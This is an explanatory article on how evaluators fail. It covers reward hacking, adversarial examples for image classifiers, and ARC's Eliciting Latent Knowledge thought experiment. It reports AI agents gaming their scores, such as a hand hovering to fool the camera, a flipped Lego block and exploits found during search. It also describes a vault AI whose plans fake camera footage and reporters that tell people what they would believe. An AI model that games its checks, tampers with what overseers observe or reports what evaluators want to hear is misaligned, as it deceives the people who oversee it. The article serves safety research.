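# Fooling an evaluator's observations versus producing bad outcomes that it misjudges

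## Two ways an evaluator can be wrong

In artificial intelligence, an evaluator is whatever scores the outcome of a system's work. It may be a person rating answers, a set of tests run on a computer program, an AI model acting as judge, or a reward model, which is a neural network trained to predict what people would approve of. During training, developers use the scores to adjust a system so that it does more of whatever scored well. Afterwards, or instead, they can have a search procedure generate many candidate actions or solutions and keep the ones with the highest scores. The result of either method depends on the evaluator's scores, which are sometimes wrong.

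An evaluator can approve a bad outcome because it received false or incomplete information, or because it misjudged information that was true and sufficient. For example, a health inspector might pass a filthy restaurant because the owner had locked the door to the back kitchen, or because the inspector saw the mould and thought it harmless. Better training would prevent the mistake about the mould. It would help much less with the locked door, though an experienced inspector might wonder why it was locked.

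### What evaluators are for

Chess and Atari games have a built-in measure of success, but most useful tasks, such as answering email or running a business, do not. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposes learning one from people. A reward model learns from a user's feedback on an agent's behavior, and the agent trains against the reward model. The reward model rates the agent's attempts in place of the user because training takes far more attempts than any person could rate.

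Their proposal assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They support this assumption with an analogy from the theory of computation. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. If the assumption holds, people can train systems to do things that they could not do themselves.

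The evaluators now in use differ mainly in where the judgement comes from. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models that developers fit to human rankings of paired answers, AI judges that replace the human raters, and automatic checkers such as unit tests for code. All of them reduce complicated work to something simple, often a single number, so very different pieces of work can get the same score. For example, a checker that looks only at the final answer may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

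An evaluator can also steer a system that does no learning and improves through selection. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies AlphaEvolve, a search system that keeps a population of computer programs, to 67 mathematical problems. A language model proposes altered versions of the better programs, fixed code runs and scores each version, and the high scorers become the starting point for the next round.

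### Why a search for high scores finds the mistakes

Picking the option with the highest estimated value tends to favour overestimates, even when nothing in the system is clever or hostile. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who take value estimates at face value and pick the highest should expect disappointment, even when every estimate is unbiased. In their example, three options each have a true value of exactly zero, and each estimate is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. The same calculation gives about 1.54 for ten options and about 3.24 for a thousand, all still with a true value of zero, because a wider search has more overestimates to choose from.

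The errors in that illustration are random noise. A trained evaluator's errors are more persistent. The same kind of input repeatedly gets the same wrong score, so a system that trains against the evaluator can learn to produce that input. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment on Atari games in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its score in the actual game plummeted.

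Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that if an agent can adopt any policy, including ones that act partly at random, two reward functions that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them gives the same reward to everything. A score that is good enough for judging ordinary behaviour is not guaranteed to remain so once an agent optimises for it.

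How much hacking occurs in practice depends on how strongly the system is optimized for the score. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI pointed out that when an evaluator supplies the training signal, training rewards the system for exploiting the evaluator. A system that learns by imitating human demonstrations has much less incentive to do so, since it isn't rewarded for a high score. A comparison in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also suggests that reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards, increases hacking. On a benchmark of tool-use tasks, the exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a sibling model that had gone through reinforcement learning. This is one pair of models under one test protocol, so the size of the jump may not carry over to others.

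Georgiev and colleagues encountered the same problem in mathematics, where invalid solutions received high scores, and called it a "cheating phenomenon". Some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but a computer can check this only at a finite number of points. The search exploited this by finding functions that were positive at every checked point but dipped below zero in between. It also exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models that formed part of some set-ups. The first failure came from the limited observations the checker received, whereas an unreliable answer from a language model may be a plain error of judgement.

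### Adversarial examples as an analogy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known examples are photographs whose pixels an attacker has changed too slightly for a person to notice. A classifier that labeled the original correctly then mislabels the altered version with high confidence. Researchers have known about this effect in image classifiers since 2013.

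Writers on AI risk use these pictures as an analogy for something that could go wrong inside an agent. A learned value model, which scores outcomes, is a neural network much like the classifier. The agent's planner, which searches for the actions whose predicted results score highest, plays the attacker's role, though nobody designed it to attack anything. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that a function that is right nearly all the time on natural inputs is not safe as the guide for an enormous search through unnatural ones. Leike and colleagues made the same comparison but noted a limit. Someone who attacks an image classifier can usually choose any pixels, whereas an agent has to cause real events in its environment that produce the fooling input.

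Researchers have long disagreed about how far such flaws can be fixed. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, predicted that networks trained on labelled examples would keep "weird squiggles" in what they had learned, which a powerful enough intelligence could find and no realistic amount of computing power would remove. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, guessed that a large enough model with enough data could learn to resist them by training on adversarial examples. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* tentatively favours Christiano's view, because in later experiments, attacks on classifiers hardened against them also changed what people saw in the pictures.

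The analogy could illustrate either mistake. A doctored photograph is a false record of the scene, which suggests that the evaluator has bad information. But a person looking at the same photograph reads it correctly, so the evaluator's judgement may be at fault instead. Telling the two mistakes apart requires some notation.

### Outcome, observation and score

Let s be the outcome, the state of the world that results. Let o be the observation, everything the evaluator receives about the outcome, such as images, sensor readings, test results, and written reports. U(s) is the true value of the outcome, and V(o) is the score the evaluator gives based on o. The evaluator approves a bad outcome when V(o) is high and U(s) is low.

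Using a separate letter for the observation matters. Wang and colleagues define a "proxy gap" as the true reward for an answer minus the reward the evaluator gives it, with both calculated from the same prompt and answer. This works well for a short answer that the evaluator reads in full. But the definition has no term for what the evaluator observes, so it can't represent a problem such as a camera that points the wrong way.

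Suppose an AI system has to keep a diamond safe, and an evaluator scores its plans from camera footage. U(s) is 1 if the diamond is still there in state s and 0 if it is gone.

An evaluator's error is recoverable when a better judge, given the same observation, would avoid it. Suppose a thief takes a diamond while the camera feed replays old footage. The footage matches what the camera would have sent on a quiet night, so no judge could detect the theft from it alone. The observation is misleading, and the error is not recoverable.

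Suppose instead that the thief adds faint noise to the picture of the empty stand, and the evaluator scores the picture as showing a diamond. The observation is again misleading, since the camera never recorded that pattern of pixels. But a person who looks at the picture still sees an empty stand, so it still contains the information needed to correct the error.

Or the thief leaves a glass copy in plain view. The camera works perfectly, and the footage is sharp enough for a jeweller to recognise glass, but the evaluator scores it as a diamond. The observation is truthful and sufficient, and the evaluator has misjudged the outcome. If the footage were too coarse to distinguish glass from diamond, it would be incomplete, and the jeweller could do no better than the evaluator.

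An early AI safety paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), draws much the same distinction under other names. Under "partially observed goals", it describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. Under "abstract rewards", it discusses neural networks that have to recognise a concept and can be fooled by adversarial inputs. It adds that making a network resist such inputs would address only some kinds of reward gaming.

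Both kinds of error have occurred in real training runs. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover its hand between the object and the camera, so that the human evaluator thought it had succeeded. In another task, the agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the score depended on the height of the red block's underside. The agent flipped the red block upside down, and the formula gave this bad outcome a high score based on a correct height. But whether the Lego case counts as a misjudgment can depend on what one includes in the evaluator. If the evaluator is only the formula, which received a single height, its observations were very limited. If the evaluator is the designer's whole scoring set-up, which had access to the positions of both blocks, its observations were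 sufficient and the formula judged them badly.

Leike and colleagues make a slightly different distinction, between gaming, in which the reward model gives a high score to bad behaviour, and tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, including the observations it uses. More accurate reward models would in principle fix gaming, while tampering may require stronger protection of the software and hardware. The hovering hand fits neither category neatly, because the agent didn't tamper with any equipment and a better judge of that one picture might still have been fooled.

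### Splitting the error

The evaluator's error can be divided into a part due to judgement and a part due to missing information. The division below is an original analysis, not a published result, though it uses standard probability.

Write E(U | o) for the average true value of the outcomes that come with the observation o. If 100 plans produce the same footage and 70 of them kept the diamond, then E(U | o) is 0.70, and a judge with nothing but the footage should give a score of 0.70. The total error is then the sum of two parts:

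V(o) − U(s) = (V(o) − E(U | o)) + (E(U | o) − U(s))

The first bracket is the judgement part, the gap between the evaluator's score and the score that the observation justifies. The second is the information part, the gap between the justified score and the truth. For the glass copy and the noisy picture, the observation reveals the theft, so E(U | o) is close to 0 and nearly all of the error is in the judgement part. For the replayed footage, we cannot tell how the error divides without knowing how often such footage accompanies a theft.

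Suppose developers collect 100 ordinary plans whose footage shows the diamond in place, check the vault after each, and find the diamond there 98 times. The evaluator learns to give such footage a score of 0.98, which is correct for these plans. The developers then let a planner search widely for plans that lead to good footage. They check another 100 plans whose footage shows the diamond, and only 40 kept it, because the search found many ways to get the footage without the diamond. The evaluator still gives these plans 0.98, when the correct score is 0.40.

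| | Ordinary plans | Plans from the search |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond kept | 98 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Score the evaluator gives | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Score the footage justifies | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Judgement part | 0 | 0.58 |
| Information part, for a stolen diamond | 0.98 | 0.40 |

In both columns a stolen diamond produces a total error of 0.98. Among ordinary plans, all of that error comes from missing information, since the judge did as well as anyone could and was unlucky. Among the plans from the search, 0.58 of it comes from misjudgement. The footage, the theft and the score are the same in both cases, and only the way someone chose the plan differs. The split between the two kinds of error therefore depends on what the evaluator may assume about that choice.

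One could object that it is unfair to blame the judge for the 0.58, because it receives only footage, and the footage doesn't show that a search produced the plan. Measuring the new figure of 40 in 100 also requires opening the vault, and a harder search would change the figure again. On this view, the right comparison is still with ordinary plans, and the whole 0.98 counts as missing information.

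The averages are a reason to blame the judge, at least when the developers know that a search is running. Across the 100 plans from the search, the information part is +0.40 for each of the 60 thefts, which totals 24, and 0.40 − 1 = −0.60 for each of the 40 plans that leave the diamond in place, which totals −24. The totals cancel, so missing information makes a properly calibrated judge err in both directions but does not make it too generous overall. The average score was 0.98 and the average true value was 0.40, and the judgement part accounts for the whole gap of 0.58. If ordinary plans are the standard instead, the information part no longer averages to zero, and it includes the same 0.58.

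Lowering the score for such footage to 0.40 would correct the average, and it might lead the planner to choose a different plan, such as one whose footage justifies a score of 0.90. But it would not separate the 40 kept diamonds from the 60 stolen ones. To do that, the evaluator needs more information, such as a record of what the plan did to the camera. Amodei and colleagues mention a mathematical result that, even when a system sees only part of the world, some reward function of its actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective. A robot's reward could then take into account that it had closed its eyes. They add that such a function often involves complicated long-term dependencies and is prohibitively hard to use in practice.

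## Image classifiers: altered pictures and altered objects

An image classifier is an evaluator that receives a picture and outputs a confidence for each label on a fixed list, such as "panda" or "stop sign". The observation is the picture, and the outcome is whatever stood in front of the camera. Most of the basic results on fooling classifiers date from 2014 to 2020, when the models were much weaker than today's.

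### Calculating a small change that fools a classifier

Developers train a classifier to reduce its loss, a number that is large when the classifier confidently gives the wrong label. For each training picture, they calculate the gradient of the loss, which shows whether raising or lowering each of the network's weights would reduce the loss, and then adjust the weights slightly. An attacker can run almost the same calculation on a finished classifier, but keep the weights fixed and adjust the pixels to increase the loss.

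Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, published a one-step version called the fast gradient sign method:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, θ stands for the network's weights, and J is the cost. The gradient ∇ₓJ contains one number per pixel value, and the attacker uses only the sign of each number, +1 or −1. Every pixel value then moves by the same small amount ε, up for +1 and down for −1.

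The best-known example in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" starts with a photograph that a classifier labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Changing each pixel value by 0.007, about one step on the 256-step brightness scale that image files use, produced a picture that looks the same to a person. The classifier labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 150,000 pixel values by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. Moving every pixel by 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 10.5. If the directions are random instead, the changes mostly cancel and the total typically moves by only about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks behave enough like this sum to be affected in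 the same way.

The method also worked on whole test sets. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. With ε at 0.25, one network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%, although people can still read them easily. Stronger attacks soon followed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that researchers designed the one-step method for speed, and that taking many smaller steps within the same limit works better.

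In the panda example, the animal is unchanged and only the picture of it is misleading. The error can be corrected, because a person shown the same pixels still answers "panda".

To reduce these errors, Goodfellow and colleagues also trained on altered pictures, and the error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained with random noise of the same size still got 86% to 90% of the altered digits wrong. The network trained on altered pictures was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% in its remaining mistakes.

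This kind of training needs a correct label for each altered picture, and the usual procedure copies the label from the original. The copied label is still correct for the panda, but it is wrong if the change is large enough to turn the object into something else.

### When the object changes and the answer does not

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) defined two opposite failures. Let f(x) be the classifier's label for a picture x and h(x) the label that people give it. Both definitions start from a picture that the classifier labels correctly and allow only changes within a distance ε.

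- In a sensitivity-based example, the classifier's label changes although the true label doesn't: f(x*) ≠ f(x) and h(x*) = h(x). The altered panda is one.
- In an invariance-based example, the true label changes and the classifier's label doesn't: f(x*) = f(x) and h(x*) ≠ h(x). People must also still recognise the new picture as something on the list.

Replacing the diamond in the vault with a glass copy is like an invariance-based adversarial example, because the evaluator's score stays the same even though the object has changed.

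*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes an image classifier that discards no information until its final step, whereas ordinary classifiers discard most of it along the way. The classifier turns a picture's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, uses 1,000 of them as scores for 1,000 labels, and leaves the rest unused. Because this calculation can be reversed, Jacobsen and colleagues could combine the label scores from one photograph with the unused numbers from another and compute the picture that would produce both.

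The resulting pictures looked like the second photograph, yet the classifier gave them exactly the same 1,000 outputs as it gave the first. The classifier's unusual design doesn't seem to be the cause. Its error rate on ordinary photographs was 29.5%, about the same as two standard networks of the time, and a similar attack that searched for approximate matches also worked on a conventional network.

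Jacobsen and colleagues blamed the training objective, which doesn't reward using more features once a few of them already predict the label. To test this, they added a single pixel to each MNIST digit, whose position indicated the digit. The classifier made no errors on the training digits, but its error rate was 57% on test digits without the pixel. They then added a second classifier that tried to read the digit from the unused numbers, and trained the main network to prevent this, so that information about the digit had to go into the scores. The error rate fell to 35%, which is still high for handwritten digits.

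They also pointed out that, without a limit on the size of the change, the same picture can count as either type. For example, a picture that people see as a panda and the classifier labels "gibbon" is sensitivity-based if the attacker started from a photograph of a panda, and invariance-based if the attacker started from a photograph of a gibbon and repainted it. The names describe how the picture was made, and the classifier's mistake is the same in both cases.

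An image file alone doesn't show whether the observation was misleading. Suppose someone takes a sheet of paper with a 3 on it, redraws the digit as a 5, and scans the page. If the classifier still answers "3", it has misjudged a truthful picture. Now suppose someone leaves the 3 on the paper and edits the scan to show a 5. The answer "3" is then wrong about the scan but happens to be right about the paper, and a careful human reader would be fooled. This ambiguity is a reason to be careful when applying results about digit images to evaluators that judge the world through images.

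### Why resisting small changes can cause the opposite mistake

A classifier that gives every picture the same answer is useless, even though altering a picture can never change its answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses this extreme case to show that resistance to such attacks is a poor goal on its own, and also gives a less extreme example with digits.

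Their classifier rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, with a cut-off of 0.5, and then labels the rounded picture. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so rounding hardly affects ordinary accuracy and removes most small changes. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.4 and starts with a clean "1". The attacker fades the upright stroke and draws two faint new strokes that turn the digit into a "4". The numbers below are illustrative.

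| Part of the picture | Original "1" | Altered picture | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright stroke | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Two new strokes | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Background | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

A person sees a grey 4 in the altered picture. After rounding, the picture is identical to the original 1, so the classifier classifies it as a 1 with the same confidence as before. A standard robustness test would count this as correct, because the test gives the altered picture the original's label.

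The rounding happens inside the classifier, so this is an error of judgement. If the camera had done the rounding, the classifier would have received an incomplete observation, and even a better classifier could not have found the 4.

Tramèr and colleagues tested how far the problem extends to real defences. For each of 100 random test digits, they searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. They then altered the original to look more like that image, using one of two limits. The first restricted how many pixels could change, and in one case they turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 of the 784 pixels. The second let every pixel change, but by at most 0.3 or 0.4. They also made 50 altered digits by hand in an image editor.

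Forty people looked at the altered digits, mixed in with unaltered ones, to check whether the digits had really changed. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. The automatic search succeeded on 55 of 100 digits when the limit was on the number of pixels changed, and on 37 when each pixel could change by at most 0.4. Under the 0.4 limit, 88% of the digits altered by hand succeeded, so the automatic search missed many changes that a person with an image editor could find.

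Classifiers with stronger defences against small changes did worse on these digits. The table shows results for four classifiers, with changes limited to 0.3 per pixel. The first column of results covers ordinary attacks, which are supposed to leave the digit the same, and the second covers digits that people agreed had changed.

| Classifier | Correct under ordinary attack | Agrees with people on changed digits |
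|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 33% |
| Analysis by Synthesis | 8% | 14% |
| Analysis by Synthesis, binary version | 77% | 0% |
| Trained on altered digits | 92% | 0% |

The second column is based on a minority of the 100 altered digits, so a single digit can change a figure by a few points. But the pattern also held when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of classifiers to resist larger and larger changes. Each increase in resistance made the classifiers more vulnerable to invariance-based attacks, and even those trained with a limit of 0.1 were more vulnerable than a classifier with no defence.

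Mathematical guarantees did not prevent the problem. One defence came with a proof that, for at least 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could make the classifier give a wrong answer. On the 100 altered digits, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time, as the proof would suggest, but it agreed with people on only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, agreement was 12%. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no change of this size can turn a picture of one digit into a picture of another.

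The distance between two pictures' pixels is a poor measure of how much the pictures differ in meaning. In one photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed the pixels by the same total distance as a random pattern that nobody would notice. This makes it hard to set a limit on the pixel changes that a classifier is trained to ignore. A limit small enough to exclude the pineapple leaves the classifier unprotected against some harmless changes beyond the limit, while a larger one trains it to call the pineapple a goldfinch.

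Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfect measure of distance between pictures is as hard as classifying them. If a measure always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, one could keep a single example of each class and label any new picture without error by its nearest example.

Ordinary test scores don't reveal the problem, because standard datasets contain shortcuts. In MNIST, for instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, even after large changes to the pixels. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped somewhat, but classifiers trained to resist large changes still did worse on the altered digits than an undefended classifier.

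A related side effect appeared in agents that play video games. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) altered the screen in simple ways, such as blurring it, rotating it by a degree or two, or shifting it by a pixel. Several of these changes hurt the performance of agents trained to resist small calculated changes more than that of ordinary agents. Training an evaluator to resist the changes its developers anticipate may therefore make it less resistant to others, and it could miss when an outcome goes bad.

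### Marks on real objects

An adversarial example doesn't have to involve a small change, as Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term, emphasises. Changes to physical objects count too.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They calculated the pattern to work from different distances and angles. In the laboratory, the target classifier gave every image of the sign the wrong label that the researchers had chosen. In video from a moving vehicle, it gave that label to 84.8% of the frames.

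The stop sign with stickers is a misjudged outcome, because the camera recorded it accurately. It is also a sensitivity-based example, like the panda. Any driver would still recognise a stop sign, so the true label stayed the same while the classifier's answer changed. So an error can be sensitivity-based whether or not the observation is truthful.

Unlike a classifier, which labels a picture already centred on one object, a detector has to find and label objects in a whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a reply to the physical attack, reported that the stickers did not fool standard detectors. This result covers only the attacks and detectors of the time.

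An attacker can also leave the object alone and tamper with the camera. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a sticker with a pattern of dots that goes on the camera's lens, where someone looking through the camera is unlikely to notice it. The sign is untouched, but the classifier's observation of it is misleading. The resulting error may look the same as with stickers on the sign, so an engineer investigating the failure would have to inspect both the sign and the lens.

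### Images generated from nothing

Other attacks start without any object. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, generated images purely to get high scores from a classifier. One method evolved a set of images, and another used the gradient to raise the score directly. Classifiers labelled some of the resulting images with 99.99% confidence, even though people could not recognise anything in them. Some looked like television static and received the label "lion".

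KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* separates such "rubbish class" images from adversarial examples proper, because they belong to no class and so have no correct label. In Tramèr and colleagues' framework, a person judging a picture may answer that no label fits, but the classifier has to choose one. Part of the error therefore comes from the classifier's limited set of answers, and adding a "none of these" option would at least make the right response possible.

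This attack resembles a planner's search more than any other attack on classifiers does, because neither has to stay close to a familiar example.

### How robust models are in 2026

Researchers have spent a decade hardening classifiers, with mixed results. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened classifiers published between 2018 and 2024 with ordinary ones. Its accuracy figures come from a public leaderboard that runs the same four attacks against every entry.

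The most resistant classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, labels 93.6% of ordinary pictures correctly, but only 75.28% when attackers may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the 30 hardened classifiers average 46.69% accuracy under attacks limited to 4 steps.

Hardening also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. On these, the hardened ImageNet classifiers scored on average 8.5 percentage points lower than ordinary networks of matching design. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model reaches 99.5%, about six points more than the most resistant one.

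These benchmarks still assume that no permitted change alters the true label, which is more plausible for changes of 8 steps than for the large changes in the digit experiments. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25 steps reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10, and they suspected that defences aimed at 32 steps were already too insensitive. A classifier that passes the current tests is therefore less likely to have been trained on wrong labels, but the tests don't measure whether it responds to real changes in the object.

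Multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary language, have the same weakness. Many of them use an image encoder, a network that turns the picture into numbers for the language model. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked models built on the open LLaVA design, and the performance of ordinary versions fell to nearly zero.

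Retraining such a model on attacked pictures made it worse on both ordinary and attacked pictures when its image encoder was fragile. Starting with an encoder hardened on a very large collection of captioned pictures raised accuracy on visual questions under strong attack by an average of 11.7% compared with earlier defences. Further training on attacked pictures added another 4.3%. These models are small by 2026 standards, and the figures may not carry over to the leading commercial ones.

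Malik and colleagues tested a defence that takes much less compute. They applied strong random changes to each picture before an ordinary model received it, which raised performance under attack to roughly the level of the hardened models. But the attacker in this test had only the model's weights and did not know about the random changes. A planner that searches against the whole evaluator would get scores that already include the effect of those changes, so it could find pictures that still fool the model.

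## The guarded diamond: a thought experiment about tampered cameras

The diamond and the vault in the earlier examples come from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Christiano, Cotra and Xu asked what happens when an AI system searches for plans that look good on camera and is better than its overseers at predicting what will really happen. In their scenario, part of the AI system has information that the evaluator lacks, and the research problem is how to extract that information.

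### How the vault's AI chooses a plan

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and of actuators such as locks and motors. Its owner can watch the diamond on camera but doesn't know how to combine the actuators to stop a skilled thief, so leaves that to an AI system.

The core of the system is a predictor, a neural network that takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, then predicts the footage the camera would record afterwards. People watch predicted footage and judge whether it looks good, and developers train another model to imitate these judgements. Before the vault acts, a planner searches through many action sequences for one whose predicted footage scores well.

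A person can follow some action sequences, but many are too complicated, and for those the owner has to rely on the footage. One of these may end with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, which may be easier to achieve than stopping the thief. The predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond, people approve, and the planner picks that sequence.

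The footage is misleading, although the predictor forecasts it correctly. It is harder to settle whether a judge could tell that it is misleading, because people see the planned actions as well as the footage. A judge who understood every step of the plan could work out that the diamond will be gone. In the scenario, the predictor works this out from the same early footage and actions, but no human judge, however careful, can understand the plan. The thought experiment therefore involves a gap in understanding as well as faked footage.

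### Asking the predictor what it knows

To forecast footage that shows the diamond after it has been stolen, the predictor has to represent the theft somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues say that the predictor "knows" about the theft, and they call such facts latent knowledge because they shape the forecast without appearing in it. They have no formal definition of knowledge and rely on clear cases, in which the fact is about something concrete in the world and an internal feature that tracks it helps the model predict well.

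Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report these facts. The proposed tool is a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in ordinary language. For each plan, the owner could ask whether the diamond will still be on the pedestal and reject the plan if the answer is no, without understanding how the theft would work.

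Developers can train the reporter only on questions that people can answer. They could let a weak AI operate the vault, so that any tampering is obvious, and train the reporter to match people's labels of what happened. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly about plans that people can't follow.

Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. The direct translator translates the predictor's representation into human terms. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the direct translator searches those points for the diamond and reports where it is. The human simulator uses only the predicted footage and the actions, and answers with what a person who saw them would believe. Their answers to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people.

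| | Diamond safe | Diamond stolen, obvious tampering | Diamond stolen, undetectable tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Direct translator | "Yes" | "No" | "No" |
| Human simulator | "Yes" | "No" | "Yes" |

If people label every training example correctly, both reporters get a perfect score, so training on those labels doesn't favour either one. Occasional labelling mistakes favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 5 examples out of 10,000, the human simulator reproduces those mistakes and still gets a perfect score, while the direct translator loses points on 5 answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest some remedies, such as penalising an answer only when people are confident that it is wrong. But they mostly set labelling mistakes aside, because training could produce the human simulator even with perfect labels. The reporter's answers would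 then add nothing to people's own judgement, and plans that fool people would score well again.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems. They call an answer honest if it gives the value the agent itself considers most probable. They replace the human simulator with an evaluation simulator, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern an agent can learn, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions is an evaluation simulator.

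Their other theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not distinguish between agents that perform equally well, it may still produce the evaluation simulator. The theorem does not rule out that training produces an honest agent by luck, or that a method that examines a model's inner workings could select for one. The proofs also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which sets aside a central part of the original problem.

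### Attempts to favour the honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues looked for better training methods by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a possible world where it would produce a dishonest reporter. A single plausible counterexample is enough to reject a method, because they want one that works however capable AI becomes. A method that fails this test can still be useful in practice.

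In one proposal, the labels come from someone who knows more than the observers. This person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws, and the operator exploits one while the observers think only of three others. A reporter that imitates these observers gets the example wrong, but one that imitates an unusually thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws, gets it right. That reporter would still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

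AI assistants could teach the operators more physics, which would extend this limit. The breaker answers that neural networks may learn some things from data with much less computing power than it takes to teach them to people, in which case the predictor would stay ahead of the operators.

Other proposals penalise the human simulator for the way it works. A predictor that calculates events in order works out the theft before the footage, so developers could penalise a reporter that waits for the later results. This could fail if a thief rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain that the thief will take it. A reporter under pressure to answer early could learn to answer at that point that the diamond is safe.

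In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* records 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. One winning idea was to penalise a reporter whose answers change sharply when the world has barely changed. Suppose a thief takes one second to put up a screen showing a film of the diamond, then half a second on the next attempt, then a quarter, until the screen goes up between two frames of video. The human simulator reports a theft in every slower attempt and then abruptly stops, while the direct translator keeps giving the same answer.

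This penalty needs a measure of how much the world has changed. The obvious measure, the distance between two internal states of the predictor, is unreliable if the predictor stores facts as something like sentences, because inserting "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning. Pixel distance between pictures had the same weakness in the experiments on classifiers.

### Extra cameras and held-out sensors

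A more practical response is to install many cameras that watch one another, so that a plan would have to fool all of them at once. Christiano and colleagues agreed that independent sensors are worth having, but objected that sufficiently sophisticated plans might still defeat them. They also argued that a vault is dangerous and unstable if it needs ever more cameras to protect the diamond from its own AI system.

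Several researchers proposed adding held-out sensors. Developers install a second set of cameras or microphones that they don't train the predictor to forecast, and they show the readings to the people who label the reporter's training examples. These people then notice some tampering that the main camera misses.

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* replies that the reporter could also learn to predict the extra readings, and answer with what a person who saw all of them would believe. The system might notice the sensors, or infer their likely locations from the developers' past behaviour. Extra sensors therefore give the simulated person more information but don't make the reporter honest, and a plan that fools every sensor still passes.

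Developers could also look for tampering afterwards by having an AI design an experiment to expose it. But an experiment can itself create tampering, so developers would need to tell a discovery from a fabrication. They might assume that exposing real tampering takes fewer steps than faking it. In ARC's counterexample, exposure takes N steps after 10N + 100 steps of tampering. Tampering for 200 steps then takes 10 steps to expose, and tampering for 3,100 steps takes 300. In an untouched vault, the AI could fabricate a suspicious result in 111 steps, by tampering for 110 and exposing it with one more. The test would therefore rate the vault tampered with for 3,100 steps as safer than the untouched one.

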